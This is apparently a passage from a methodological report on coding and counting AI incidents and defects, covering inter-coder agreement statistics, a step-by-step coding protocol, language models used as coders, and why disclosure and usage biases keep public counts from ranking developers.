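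The study of 1,331 child-related incidents, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, did measure independent agreement. Two coders labeled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing their answers. For the categories of harm and the "failure modes", meaning the ways in which the system or its use went wrong, the study used Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

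If coders disagree on 20 percent of cases and chance would produce disagreement on 60 percent, alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67. The study's alpha was 0.67 for failure modes and 0.73 for harm categories. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha above 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. The study therefore treats all findings that depend on failure modes as provisional. It calls agreement on harm categories acceptable, but findings that depend on those categories are also tentative by the same convention.

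Coders had the most trouble separating improper use from malicious use, and violations of contextual norms from violations of regulation, so the rules for those distinctions needed work. A single average agreement figure for the whole codebook would have hidden this. Li and colleagues also had two people code independently and resolve every disagreement, but their description of the method gives no agreement figure, so readers can't tell how often the two coders initially disagreed.

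When counting incidents, the decision that most needs testing is whether to include a case. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. Two researchers independently decided whether to include each of 50 candidates, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. After more than sixteen rounds of revising their categories, they independently coded another 139 incidents, with kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 for the different failure modes.

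To check for missed cases, Wang and colleagues also sampled 280 of the 2,775 database entries that their search had not selected and found that 23 should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 230 entries, some of which may be duplicates, compared with the 695 incidents the study included. Missed entries can make a total much too low even when coders agree perfectly on the reports they read.

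### A protocol for coding defects

Coders can combine the best parts of these methods into the following procedure.

1. **Collect and freeze.** List the sources searched and set a closing date. Keep every candidate, including those rejected, and check a random sample of the reports that the search did not select.
2. **Admit.** Require a retrievable source and a supporting quotation. Allmendinger and colleagues go further and require a quotation and an explanation for each label, which makes errors much easier to find. Leads without support stay outside the count.
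3. **Group.** Combine reports of the same defect, give the defect a permanent identifier and write down the reason for each merge or split.
4. **Pilot the rules.** Two coders try the draft on a small sample, discuss their disagreements and revise the wording. Ranganathan and colleagues did this with about a fifth of their 156 server incidents before labeling the rest.
5. **Code blind.** Two people then code every candidate without seeing each other's answers. Calculate agreement for each field before they discuss anything, using cases that were not part of the pilot.
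6. **Adjudicate.** The coders settle disagreements by discussion, or a third person decides. Keep the original answers. If the evidence remains unclear, follow the default in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) and choose the lower score unless the source explicitly supports the higher one.
7. **Number the rules.** Each published version of the codebook gets a number and a date. If a rule changes, recode all the earlier records it affects.
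8. **Date the revisions.** Treat every field like the severity ratings, adding new values with a date and a reason instead of overwriting old ones.
9. **Report a range.** Publish the adjudicated count together with the totals that result from rejecting and from accepting all the disputed cases.

Coding everything twice is a lot of work for thousands of incidents but manageable for a few dozen defects. It also avoids the uncertainty of estimating agreement from a small sample. Ranganathan and colleagues relabeled 31 incidents and found a kappa of 0.89, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. MIT's pilot on severity used only ten incidents.

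A language model could do some of the coding. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 as their main coder, and its agreement with a human coder on 100 incidents had a kappa of 0.92. Their second coder was the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two models from one developer may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a person. A count that covers Anthropic's defects also shouldn't depend only on Anthropic's models.

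Suppose two coders judge 40 candidate defects. Both accept 18, both reject 15, and they disagree about seven. After discussion, they accept four of the seven. The published count is 22, with a range from 18, the number both initially accepted, to 25, the number at least one accepted. If one coder initially accepted four of the disputed cases and the other accepted three, kappa would be about 0.65, so the count should be labeled provisional. The default in step 6 pushes the adjudicated count towards the lower end of the range, which is another reason to publish both ends.

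### Why the counts cannot rank developers

A careful procedure makes a count reproducible, but the count still covers only defects that somebody found and made public. For each developer, the number on record is roughly

serious defects × share that somebody finds × share of those that become public

Suppose developer A's models have ten serious defects and developer B's have 20, and people find 80 percent of each developer's defects. All of those found in A's models become public, because A publishes detailed accounts of its mistakes, but only a quarter of those found in B's do. The record then shows eight defects for A and four for B, even though B's models have twice as many as A's.

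Enkrypt AI warns readers of its registry that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Companies with well-developed disclosure programs become more visible, and Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry to rank vendors. Public knowledge also depends heavily on outsiders. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents in them. Securities filings are written for investors and don't include everything a company discloses, but the result suggests that few incidents would be on record without outside reporting.

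Usage affects the share of defects that people find. A behavior that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations turns up about 100 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations, but only about once every ten days in a service with 10,000. The larger service could therefore have more recorded defects even if it has no more defects than the smaller one.

Dividing the number of defects by the number of users would not correct for this, because a defect remains one defect however many people use the model. The division would mostly reward large companies. Outsiders would need usage data to estimate how likely people were to find each defect, and disclosure data to estimate how likely a finding was to become public. Developers publish too little of either for outsiders to make these estimates well. Comparing one developer's totals over time is difficult for the same reason,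 since a company's recorded total may rise while its models improve if it starts publishing detailed accounts of its mistakes.
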